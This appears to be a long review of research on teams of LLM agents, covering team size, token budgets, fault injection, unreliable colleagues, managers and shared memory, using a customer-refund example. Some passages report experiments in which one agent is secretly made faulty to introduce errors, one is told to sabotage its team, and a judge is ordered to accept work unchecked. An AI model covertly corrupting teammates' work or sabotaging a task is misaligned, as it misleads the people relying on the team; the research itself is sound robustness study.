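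A developer can reasonably conclude that the planning agent should know what the tools can do. The study provides little evidence about dividing a long tool list among several agents, because one agent held every tool. It did not test, for example, a team in which one agent plans and carries out returns while another does the same for exchanges. It also did not vary the number of tools, so it did not test the tool penalty that Kim and colleagues proposed.

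### When the customer is a model

The choice of simulated customer can also change the result. Yang and Shi repeated three airline combinations with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default, as the customer. In the GPT-5 nano combination, the single agent's success fell to 37.3% and the team now led by 10 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 19.3. This was the only clear gain for a team in the study.

With the new customer, the team's advantage was 7.3 points larger than with GPT-5.2 as the customer, but the interval for that change runs from −3.3 to 18.0, so this doesn't establish that the switch caused the gain. With so many comparisons, one such gain could arise by chance. In the other two combinations, both with Gemini models, the team still lost 19 and 29 points.

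However, other research suggests that the customer can affect an agent's score. Yang and Shi cite a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which changing only the simulated customer raised one agent's success on τ-bench's shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. Zhou and colleagues found that many simulated customers are more cooperative than people. Whether a single agent scores above or below 45% may therefore depend on who the customer is, which makes any rule based on that number harder to apply.

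The agent also needs information from the customer, and adding teammates doesn't make that information easier to get. Only the orchestrator can ask Mei Davis whether she still has her gift card, so the other agents have to wait for her answer to reach them.

### Several jobs at once

Teams do much better when their members have separate jobs to do at the same time. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons. The agents have different skills and starting places. Each sees only its own surroundings and learns about the rest from chat messages. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash.

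| Who attempted the tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Team without chat, following a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Team without chat | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Team with chat | 52.0% |
| Team with a coordinator who sees every message | 60.0% |

The team completed 52.0% of 100 tasks, but the single agent's 28.6% must come from a different number of tasks, because a score on 100 tasks would be a whole number. Shu and colleagues don't say which tasks the single agent attempted, but 28.6% equals 10 out of 35, and they used a subset of 35 tasks for other tests. The team completed 54.3% of that subset. If the single agent attempted the same subset, the team led by 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points.

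The budget in this test is the number of rounds, and each agent takes one action per round. So in a task with ten agents and 40 rounds, the team gets 400 actions and a single agent gets 40. Shu and colleagues conclude that the tasks need several agents, but they don't report a test that gave the single agent as many actions or tokens as the team.

Extra actions don't fully explain the team's advantage, since the team without chat had them too and completed only 22.9% of tasks. Communication mattered because miners and smiths have to arrange handovers. But more messages didn't necessarily lead to better results. GPT-5 mini averaged 44 messages per task and completed 36% of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 11 and completed 52%.

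A written plan did not replace communication either. The team that followed a plan but could not chat did slightly worse than the team with no plan, perhaps because its members could not adjust when a teammate fell behind. The difference could also be noise, since there were so few tasks.

The theoretical argument for a single agent doesn't apply when no single agent can be given all the information. Shu and colleagues could give every role to one agent because they controlled the game. Two companies that negotiate through their own agents can't share one agent without revealing their secrets. A team is necessary in such cases, so the useful comparison is between ways for its members to communicate.

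### Teams that read less

In many teams, each agent has to read what all the others write, so a larger team means a longer prompt for everyone. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, designed a system called ScaleMAS to avoid this. Its agents have no fixed roles and don't address one another. They share a store of short messages, and each can do three things:

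1. Publish a piece of finished work, with references to the messages it builds on.
2. Search the store, which returns only a fixed number of messages however many there are.
3. Open a particular message by its address, for example to check a reference.

The program ranks search results by two things: how well a message matches the search and how much other agents have built on it.

score = citation weight + relevance / highest relevance of any message

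Each new citation moves a message's weight a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and all weights shrink over time. On BrowseComp-Plus, the web research benchmark that Kim and colleagues also used, eight agents scored 60.0% with this ranking and 40.8% when the program ranked by keywords alone.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to 16 raised success on BrowseComp-Plus from 38.1% to 65.3%. In a debate, where every agent reads everyone's work, going from two agents to 16 increased the tokens used per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, but accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. Adding agents can therefore help or hurt on the same benchmark, depending on how they share their work.

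Qi and colleagues tested up to 128 agents on two tasks. On mathematical proofs, most of the improvement came by 16 agents, after which success levelled off just below 60%. The other task was to find 20 contradictions the researchers had planted in software documentation. Success rose with every doubling of the team, from 4.1% with one agent to 50.9% with 128. This task suits a large team because agents can search different passages and false reports don't lower the score, although anyone acting on every report would have to deal with the false ones. Scoring alone can't explain the result, since two other team designs never exceeded 7% under the same rules.

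Qi and colleagues kept the team at four agents and changed what the agents could read, to separate the effect of communication from the benefit of having more agents.

| What each agent could read | Web research | Proofs | Software issues | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's messages | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Only its own messages | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No stored messages | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

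Agents did better on all four tasks when they could read one another's messages. On web research, this accounted for about half of the gain over agents with no store, and private notes accounted for the rest. A single agent with its own store scored 38.1% on web research, the same as four separate agents without stores. Part of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore comes from keeping notes, which a single agent can also do.

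ScaleMAS beat the other team designs and sets of separate agents when all used a similar total number of tokens. This is a stricter test than AgentWorld's, but Qi and colleagues did not let one agent continue until it had used as many tokens as the whole team. Their results show that ScaleMAS is an efficient way to run several agents, but not whether a single agent with the same total budget and good notes would do as well.

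The shared store also helps when agents stop working. On the contradiction task, seven working agents scored 19.4%, and adding an eighth that failed at every step did not change the score. In another test, each agent missed each step with a fixed probability. When that probability was 80%, one agent solved 2.0% of the proofs and eight agents solved 22.0%, close to the 24.0% solved by one agent that never missed a step. On average, only 1.6 of the eight agents were present at a time. A system with a central coordinator lost more than half its score when each agent missed only 20% of steps, because the other agents could not continue without the coordinator.

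These tests cover agents that are absent or return only error messages. If other agents cite a wrong message, the ranking could spread it, and these tests do not cover that risk.

### Tokens, rounds or minutes

Adding agents to a team can save time but use more tokens, or it can use more of both. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested one to seven agents on 89 command-line tasks. A team of three had a solver, a tester that could send the work back, and an agent that wrote a summary. Larger teams added agents to explore, plan, refine and approve. The agents worked one after another, so adding members did not let parts of the job run at the same time.

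| Agents | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | Tokens written by GPT-5 mini, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | 2 |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 4.2 |

GPT-5 mini did best with five agents, but three were enough for most of the gain. That gain of 4.5 points is uncertain, since the margin of error is about 8 points if all attempts are independent. GPT-5 nano gained almost nothing, although its single agent scored far below 45%, perhaps because the model is too weak to use the other agents' work.

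Every task had a time limit, which larger teams exceeded more often. With GPT-5 mini, average timeouts per run rose from 3 with one agent to 50 with seven. The teams also used extra tokens that the single agent did not get. The teams' testers did not make success more repeatable. Of the tasks that GPT-5 mini solved at least once, it solved 42% in every run when working alone and between 36% and 46% in teams.

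Setting a budget in tokens per agent can also hide how many tokens a team uses in total. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, ran software teams of 1 to 32 agents and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents. They call this the optimal team size, but total token use kept rising as they added agents. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and a team of eight uses 50,000 each, the team uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total. This part of the study did not measure whether larger teams produced better software.

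The right kind of budget depends on which resource is scarce. Yang and Shi's token count suits a company that pays by the token better than a limit on rounds does, though the company also pays for the text its agents read. If the company has to meet a deadline, a limit on time or rounds is more useful, and a team that works in parallel has an advantage even if it uses more tokens.

A team would help little with Mei Davis's refund, because each step depends on the last, the relevant records are short, and only she can supply what is missing. A team is more likely to help with checking a year of past refunds against the shop's policy, because agents could review different orders at the same time without needing to read one another's full histories. They would almost certainly finish sooner than one agent. These studies don't show whether they would also be more accurate for the same number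 of tokens, because none compared a team with a single agent that reviews the orders in batches and starts each batch with a fresh context.

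## How far does one mistake spread through a team?

A mistake in a team passes through several agents, and each of them may catch it or repeat it. Suppose that Mei Davis's order contains a lamp as well as the water bottle, and that a fault in the look-up tool swaps their item numbers. The tool returns no error message. The return tool accepts the wrong number, because the lamp really is in her order. Mei Davis says yes, because the agent asks her about the bottle. Whether anyone notices depends on how the team works:

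- In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. A database agent reports the number, a policy adviser confirms that the customer may return a bottle, and a third agent files the return. The adviser reasons correctly but has no cause to check the number. The third agent could look it up in the product catalogue, but by now the number is simply part of its instructions.
- In a group of peers, every agent reads the same messages and can call tools. One of them might open the catalogue, find a lamp and object. But if all three call the faulty look-up tool, they will get the same wrong number, and their agreement will look like confirmation.
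- In a hierarchy, one agent can read the order and another the catalogue, and the orchestrator can compare their reports. If it asks only one of them, it accepts the number just as the chain does.

An agent can catch this fault only if it sees a second source that doesn't depend on the faulty tool. The team's structure affects how likely that is.

### Faults that are easy to see

Researchers study such mistakes by fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce an error into a tool result, a message or an agent, and compare the team's work with and without it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds faults to an existing team. It can delay, drop or shorten messages, make a tool time out or disappear, and return garbled output, but it doesn't replace correct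 values with plausible wrong ones. An agent can usually notice the faults it adds, because the agent receives an error message or text that makes no sense.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested the effect of delaying a single message or model call by one second. A two-agent team took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds longer on average. ChatDev, a larger team that designs, writes and tests software, took 48 seconds longer after a delayed model call and 59 seconds longer after a delayed message. The researchers see this as a small fault that cascades through the team. But the median increases were only 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs must have raised the averages. ChatDev's running time probably varies by many seconds even without a delay, so much of the difference could be chance. A delay also leaves a message's content unchanged, so this test doesn't show how an incorrect message affects a team.

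### One faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues studied errors that are harder to see. They made one member of each team faulty without telling the other agents. Either a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it still did its job but introduced errors, or a program intercepted its messages and altered a fifth of the lines or sentences.

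Six existing teams, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, each attempted up to four tasks: programming, arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better.

| Structure | Teams | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the result | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Programmer | Tester | 23.7% |
| Peers | Camel, SPP | Assistant or programmer | Another peer | 10.5% |
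| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | Debater or problem solver | Judge or critic | 5.5% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to the agent at the top, which sees several agents' answers to the same subtask. In MAD, for example, two debaters argue before a judge, and only one debater was faulty. The tester in a chain, by contrast, sees only one version of the program.

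Average losses were largest in programming, at 22.6%, compared with 9.9% for arithmetic, 5.4% for judging answers and 4.7% for translation. One wrong line can break a program, but a translation with one odd word may still score well. One of the two chains and one of the two peer groups were tested only on programming, which raises the expected loss for both structures. If every pairing of team and task counts equally, the increase is only about 2.4 points, far less than the gap between the chains and the hierarchies.

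A more serious limitation is that the study can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the duplicated work. A chain with two programmers and a tester who compares their programs might do just as well. The agent that gave the final result was also free of faults in every team, so the 5.5% doesn't apply to a hierarchy where that agent is faulty. Qi and colleagues found that a central agent can be a weak point.

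Stronger models did more harm when instructed to make mistakes. Rewriting an agent's instructions in this way lowered team performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of these instructions, especially when other agents asked it to correct its mistakes. Errors in meaning did more damage than errors in form, and corrupting more messages did more damage than putting more errors into each one.

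The researchers also tested two defences. One instructs every agent, in its profile, to challenge what it receives. The other adds an inspector, an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. In the best case, the two together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable teams, Self-collaboration and Camel. Injected errors also occasionally improved a team's score, by as much as 12.1% when MAD judged chatbot answers. That task had only 80 items, so the improvement could be luck.

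### Fifteen kinds of fault

A faulty agent is only one thing that can go wrong in a team. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or redirecting messages.

| Where the fault starts | Fault types |
|---|---|
| One agent's plan | A plan that can't work; a missing requirement |
| One agent's memory | Deleted messages; a history compressed too far |
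| One agent's reasoning | An invented fact |
| One agent's tool use | The wrong tool; wrong arguments; a malformed call |
| The team's setup | Conflicting roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| The user's instructions | Contradictory instructions; vague instructions |
| Messages between agents | Messages returned to the sender, repeated many times or sent to the wrong agents |

The paper tests MetaGPT on programming, Camel on online shopping, and Table-Critic on questions about tables. In Table-Critic, one agent answers, a judge checks the reasoning, and the team revises the answer if the judge finds an error. The next table takes the tasks each team completed when there was no fault and shows the share it still completed when there was one. Ranges cover the two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and in one row they also cover two fault types. A dash means the paper gives no number.

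| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Over 90% | – | About 67% |
| A plan that can't work | 44–56% | Over 89% | – |
| An invented fact | 23–45% | – | – |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% | 61–70% |
| An order to trust blindly | 0% | 6–71% | 0% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% | – |
| Misdirected or repeated messages | Over 93% | Not tested | Not tested |

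Simple code dealt with the most visible faults. MetaGPT, for example, automatically deletes duplicate messages. MetaGPT and Table-Critic both kept over 90% of their successes after wrong arguments or malformed tool calls, because a failed call returned an error and the system tried again. An invented fact triggers no error, so the team depends on an agent noticing that the fact is wrong.

MetaGPT's agents shared a pool of messages, so they could recover missing information. But each agent worked from the previous one's output, so a bad plan carried through to the end. Table-Critic, by contrast, could go back and revise its plan.

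A team that relies on one judge can fail if that judge gets a bad prompt. In Table-Critic, Jia, Deng and colleagues told the judge to accept the first agent's work without checking it, and then put errors into that work. With GPT-5, the team kept 6% of its successes. With DeepSeek-V3 it kept 71%, because DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the order. The researchers conclude that greater capability can be counterproductive. A simpler reading is that GPT-5 followed an instruction that removed the team's only check.

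The low scores for bad instructions are also hard to interpret. In one example, orders over $100 must get 10% off, but the discount may not exceed $5. No program can satisfy both rules. The right response would be to ask the user, but some of the systems had no way to do that.

The comparison between structures is weak because each team had a different kind of task. The paper's claim that designs with a review loop neutralize over 40% of the faults that cause linear workflows to collapse is based on comparing answers about tables with computer programs. Each team also attempted each task only once without a fault. Some of the successes in those runs were lucky, especially for Camel, which completed only 38% of its tasks with GPT-5. A second run without a fault would also have scored below 100%, so a score of 93% may mean that the fault did no harm.

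### Colleagues who answer the wrong question

An agent can also mislead a team with a true statement. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, introduced UnCoBench, a set of 1,000 tasks in which a main agent has to collect facts from several colleagues. In one task, a committee is choosing a director for a mine. Seven colleagues each hold different records on three candidates. Only Marcus Vance meets all the conditions, and the agent must also calculate his relocation package. The researchers then make one colleague unreliable:

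- "Missed": the colleague doesn't answer the first request.
- "Incomplete": the colleague says that he has between 5 and 30 years of experience, when he has 17 and the job requires 12.
- "Misaligned": the colleague says that he failed a background check in April, when the agent needs the result for March, which he passed.

The agent can always get the right fact by asking again, though after a misaligned reply it has to specify which result it needs. The table shows how often five of the 13 models reached the correct answer.

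| Model | Reliable colleagues | Missed | Incomplete | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 99.1% | 88.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 97.4% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 89.3% | 73.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 76.1% | 47.5% | 7.7% |

A missing reply is obvious, and most models recovered by asking again, though not always efficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 5.0 rounds per task instead of 2.2, partly because it spent rounds waiting. It followed up after a misaligned reply in only 46.6% of tasks, compared with 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. The two models performed almost equally well with reliable colleagues, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this difference.

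The misaligned reply gives the wrong month, so an agent that reads carefully can spot the problem. Mei Davis's swapped item numbers show no sign of error, and the faulty tool would return the same numbers every time the agent asked. Tool errors of this kind are therefore probably harder to catch than misaligned replies.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested what the agents lacked by giving six models increasingly specific hints after a misaligned reply. The hints ranged from a note that something needed fixing to the exact correction to request. With the most specific hint, four models did nearly as well as with reliable colleagues, so they could repair the error once told what to request, but had not detected it or worked out what to ask. The other two, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B, still did badly. When there was a single fault, a warning in the prompt that some colleagues may be unreliable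 changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

### One fault, several faults and mixed faults

More unreliable colleagues usually meant lower accuracy, but a second fault did not always do as much harm as the first. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 97.4% with reliable colleagues, 35.1% with one misaligned reply and 29.1% with two. If it had handled each misaligned reply independently, it would have scored about 13% with two. An agent that checks one reply probably checks the others too. When colleagues missed requests, each additional silent colleague did more harm than the last. The same model scored 96.2% with one silent colleague, 86.6% with two and 70.3% with three. If the failures were independent, it should have stayed above 93%, so keeping track of several unanswered requests seems to be difficult in itself.

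In the mixed setting, one colleague gives a misaligned reply, another leaves out a value and a third misses the first request. Accuracy should fall even if the faults don't affect one another, because the agent has to repair all three. A rough prediction is

expected accuracy = misaligned × incomplete × missed / reliable²

| Model | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 45.2% |
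| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 19.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 12% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5% | 13.5% |

The need for three repairs explains most of the drop. But the two strongest models did about 15 to 20 points worse than the prediction, so combining the faults also made them harder to handle. This may be because once an agent has obtained the missing reply and value, it treats its evidence as complete and overlooks the misaligned fact.

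Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.7% with a misaligned reply alone and higher with all three faults. With all three, it averaged 4.5 rounds instead of 2.4, so the missing reply may have prompted it to ask more questions.

### A manager who can send work back

The main agent in UnCoBench could ask its colleagues for more information. Many systems for building teams go further and let a manager reject an agent's work and order a revision. That helps only if the manager acts on the problems it sees. *From MAS to MARS* (Bai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested a manager and three other agents that played robots in a simulated hospital. When a nurse or doctor was unavailable, the manager had to arrange a solution. Using GPT-4o, the manager judged almost perfectly whether tasks had succeeded, but it did not handle the reported failure in time in any of ten runs, including five in which it had written instructions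 for dealing with failures.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, September 2026) tested what happens when a manager does use its authority. Teams made up of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops, based on product listings and customer reviews. Two teams, with the same models in the same roles, covered each laptop. The manager could send work back at most twice in the hierarchical team, but could only comment in the flat team.

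The hierarchical and flat teams had the same roles, workers' instructions, tools and data, so this is a much cleaner comparison than one between two complete systems. But they differed by slightly more than the single link Agachan and colleagues describe, because the hierarchical team's manager also read all the work so far, while the flat team's manager read only the latest piece.

Five language models judged every report on a scale from 1 to 5. For usefulness, the flat teams averaged 4.72 and the hierarchical teams 4.62 (p = 0.009). The flat teams led by about 0.09 points for clarity, but for three of the five judges, leaving out that judge's scores made the difference non-significant. A program checked the technical specifications in each report against the listing and found one error in the 86 reports, in a report by a hierarchical team. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

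The difference arose during revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft was about as cautious, varied and long as the flat team's report. In the runs with a revision, the second draft kept most of the text but added words such as "may" and "could". The final hierarchical reports had 53% more of these words than the flat ones, at about the same length. In the 11 runs where the manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the flat ones.

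The revisions may not have made the reports worse for readers. Some laptops had only a handful of reviews, so more cautious wording could be more accurate, and the word count doesn't show whether the caution was justified or evasive. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices and often disagreed with each other.

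Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and does harm when the manager can only give an opinion. Their data give some support to the second claim. The study didn't test the first, because the specifications were almost always right and the manager had almost nothing to correct.

Other comparisons have found mixed results for hierarchies. Agachan and colleagues cite one study in which flat teams did better on commonsense and social reasoning, and another in which a layered team did better on reading comprehension and questions that require several facts. They suggest that hierarchies do better when a manager can easily check a short answer. This would fit the view Horling and Lesser set out in 2004, in research on multi-agent systems, that no form of organization is best in every environment.

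### When the best member is outvoted

A flat team can lose good work too. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four agents discuss questions for four rounds without assigned roles, and then vote. They compared each team with its best member:

relative gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

The gap between a team and its best member is given as a share of the best member's score, so if that member scores 80% alone and the team scores 60%, the gap is 25%. On five sets of difficult questions, teams that combined strong and weak models had gaps of 6.3% to 41.1%. Each set had only 100 questions, so the smallest gaps may be partly due to chance, but the largest is too big to explain that way.

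The team might have failed to recognize the expert, or it might have recognized the expert and not followed its advice. To find out which, the researchers told some teams who the expert was. In the Lost at Sea task, teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and one agent was given the official reasoning beforehand. Naming this expert helped only a little, and teams still did much worse than the expert alone. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier research that the paper cites. The models in this task, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, are old and small, but teams with newer models such as GPT-5 also failed to match their best member on the difficult questions.

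In the transcripts, agents compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's. They did this more in larger teams, and teams that compromised more tended to do worse. Pappu and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may contribute.

The same habit protected teams from sabotage. When the researchers instructed one agent to make the team fail, performance hardly fell. An expert and a saboteur each have one vote in four and disagree with the majority, so a team that gives little weight to unusual views will resist both. To do better, the team needs a way to tell them apart, such as by running the dissenting agent's program or looking up the fact in question.

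### Why a hierarchy can contain faults but add little

Two of these results seem to conflict. Hierarchies lost the least when one member was faulty, but a manager's authority brought no improvement when the researchers injected no fault. Part of the explanation is how often there is something to fix. Let e be the share of work that is wrong before the manager checks it, c the share of wrong work that the check repairs, and d the share of correct work that it spoils:

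change in success = e × c − (1 − e) × d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager repairs 60% of wrong work and spoils 5% of correct work.

| Share of work that is wrong | Change in success |
|---|---|
| 100%, because a researcher corrupts it every time | +60 points |
| 10% | +1.5 points |
| 2% | −3.7 points |

This manager helps only if more than about 8% of the work is wrong. In the study by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, the message fault by default corrupted every message from the faulty agent, so there was always an error to catch. In the laptop reports, almost every specification was right from the start.

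Injected faults are also easier to catch by comparing agents' reports, because they affect only one agent. Natural errors are often shared. If three agents run on the same model, they may misread a rule in the same way, and the manager will see three reports that agree. This may be one reason why centralized teams in Kim and colleagues' study failed about as often as single agents, even though the centralized teams' trace-based error amplification was much lower than the 17.2 for independent teams.

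A team that loses less to a fault can still score lower than one that loses more. Suppose a fault lowers a hierarchy's success rate from 60% to 57% and a chain's from 80% to 64%. The hierarchy has lost 5% of its original rate and the chain 20%, but the chain still succeeds more often.

The most valuable checks rarely spoil correct work. One such check is comparing the item number with the product catalogue before filing Mei Davis's return, because a correct number will nearly always match. This is worth doing even if the look-up tool is seldom wrong, since the shop accepts only one return per order. Telling an agent to rewrite the message to her involves no such comparison, and the new version may be no better.

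## Should the agents in a team share one memory?

An agent that saves a mistake to persistent memory can carry it into later tasks. In a team, the developer also has to decide which agents can read that memory. Suppose three agents maintain the shop's refund software. A planner divides up each job, a writer produces the code and a tester runs it. The tester finds that the payment service rejects refunds with more than two decimal places, and saves a note about it. It also wrongly notes that nobody needs to test gift-card refunds because another program handles them.

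With private stores, each agent reads and writes only its own notes. With a shared store, all three agents use the same notes. A mixed design gives each agent a private store and adds a common one. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested each design. In its mixed version, records of past tasks stay private, while procedures that a model writes from several successful records go into the common store.

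| Design | What the writer can learn from the tester's work | What unhelpful material the writer may find |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Only what the tester puts in a message | Its own outdated or mistaken notes |
| Shared | Everything the tester saved, including the decimal rule | Notes about planning and testing, and the false gift-card note |
| Mixed | Procedures based on the tester's records | A false procedure, without the private record that might expose it |

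*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four failures of shared memory: losing track of where an entry came from, leaks to agents that shouldn't see an entry, outdated entries and unresolved contradictions. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) points out that a mixed design also needs rules for what to publish and which store to search.

Agents need a shared memory if they have no other way to exchange what they know. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of two agents half of a calculation and no way to send messages. With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another. With private stores that looked the same to the agents, they never did, because neither had the numbers for the other half. The coding team can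 send messages, so it loses less by using private stores.

### Private stores in a coding test

Wu and colleagues used 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. Their system, LLMA-Mem, gives an agent the three best matches from memory before the agent acts. Every few tasks, the system looks for records of successful tasks with similar lessons and has a model turn them into a procedure. It also keeps notes on what each agent is good at.

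Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the quality of each result and of the agents' communication. The main measure, intended to capture learning over time, starts with the average of those two grades for each task. It then takes the running average after every task, and averages those running averages:

overall score = (1/T) × Σ (average score on tasks 1 to t), for t = 1 to T

This gives most weight to early tasks, before the team has learned much. With 100 tasks, the first counts for 5.2% of the overall score and the last for 0.01%. The first 50 together count for 84%. A memory that became useful late would hardly affect the overall score.

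The table shows the coding results for Qwen3-32B, with a new set of procedures after every five tasks.

| Store | Task score | Communication score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 44.2 | 48.0 |
| Private | 49.7 | 46.7 | 49.4 |
| Shared | 46.8 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Mixed | 46.5 | 40.3 | 46.9 |

Private stores did best on all three measures, but their task score was only 0.4 points higher than with no memory. Most of the task-score gap between private and shared stores therefore comes from shared stores scoring lower than no memory.

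Wu and colleagues attribute this to mismatched roles, since a tester's procedure may be useless to a writer. That is plausible because their retrieval method ranks entries by how well they match the search and how well they worked before, but not by role. If the planner, writer and tester all search a shared store with the task description, they will get the same three entries. The mixed design has the same weakness, because an agent searches the procedures first and uses its private records only if no procedure fits.

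One procedure from a private store fits this explanation less well. It belongs to agent 2, but its first step is an instruction for agent 1, which can't read it. The procedure had succeeded in 24 of 46 uses.

The ranking is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues compared the three designs on one model and report no repeat runs, so differences of a few points could be noise. With private stores, the overall score fell to 45.1 when the system wrote procedures after every two tasks, 46.9 after every ten and 47.3 after every 20. All three scores are below those for the shared store and for no memory. The researchers tested shared and mixed stores only at the interval that worked best for private stores, so the comparison is weak evidence for private memory.

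### More experience or more agents?

Adding LLMA-Mem raised the overall score by an average of 1.5 points across the four models and three kinds of task, and the changes ranged from −0.6 to +5.9. Wu and colleagues then varied the number of agents on 16 research tasks, with memory always on. The table gives the task scores, because a communication score means little for an agent that works alone.

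| Agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-next-80B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 61.0 | 72.3 |
| 3 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 58.0 | 72.9 |
| 5 | 77.3 | 73.8 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| 7 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.7 |

Seven agents used 5.0 to 6.7 times as many tokens as one. Qwen3-next-80B did much better work with seven agents, but the work of the other three models barely improved.

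Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that a smaller team can beat a larger one when memory helps it reuse experience. In their two examples, three agents beat five with Qwen3-32B, and five beat seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both differences in the overall score are under one point, and the first of the 16 tasks alone counts for 21% of that score.

Scores rose over the sequence for every model and team size. The teams may have learned, or the early tasks may have been harder. Because every team had memory, the experiment can't separate these explanations or show whether experience helps a small team more than a large one. Answering either question would require running each team size with and without memory on the same tasks.

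Wu and colleagues report that LLMA-Mem reduced token use by up to 171.7% compared with other memory systems, but a reduction cannot exceed 100%. If they mean that another system used 171.7% more tokens than LLMA-Mem, the largest saving is 63%.

### Memory for the orchestrator or the workers

In *LEGOMem*, Han, Couturier and colleagues (2026) asked which members of a team should receive memory. Each team did office tasks and had an orchestrator and separate worker agents for Word, Excel, email and other applications. A team running on GPT-4o first attempted 148 tasks without memory. A model then used the team's 93 successful runs to write summaries of whole tasks for the orchestrator and of single subtasks for the workers.

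The researchers then tested teams on 152 new tasks, three times each. The table shows success rates for the simplest of their three retrieval methods.

| Who received memory | GPT-4o for all agents | GPT-4o orchestrator, GPT-4o-mini workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| Workers | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Orchestrator | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| Both | 58.4% | 48.0% |

With the smaller workers, the orchestrator's memory accounted for nearly all of the gain. When the whole team used GPT-4o, both kinds of memory seemed to help, and their combined effect was roughly the sum of the two. The 3.5-point difference between orchestrator and worker memory in that team could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 6 points even if all attempts are independent.

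Han and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's advantage to its role in planning. If the orchestrator never assigns a necessary step, it doesn't help that a worker knows how to do it. In one example, a team without memory had to find the earliest email but read only the first one it opened. With memory, the team read all the emails and compared their dates.

The results by difficulty support this explanation. In the team with smaller workers, giving memory only to the orchestrator barely changed success on tasks in a single application (45.1% to 45.8%). Success rose from 48.9% to 68.9% on tasks with two applications, and from 17.0% to 32.8% on tasks with three or more. The orchestrator also used its memory after making the plan. When the orchestrator in the all-GPT-4o team could consult its memory only to plan or replan, success fell from 58.4% to 53.5%, even though the workers kept their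 memory.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the orchestrator's role, because the orchestrator also received more information. It got five complete task summaries, while each worker got parts of past tasks that concerned its own application. The orchestrator could pass useful details from those summaries to the workers in its instructions.

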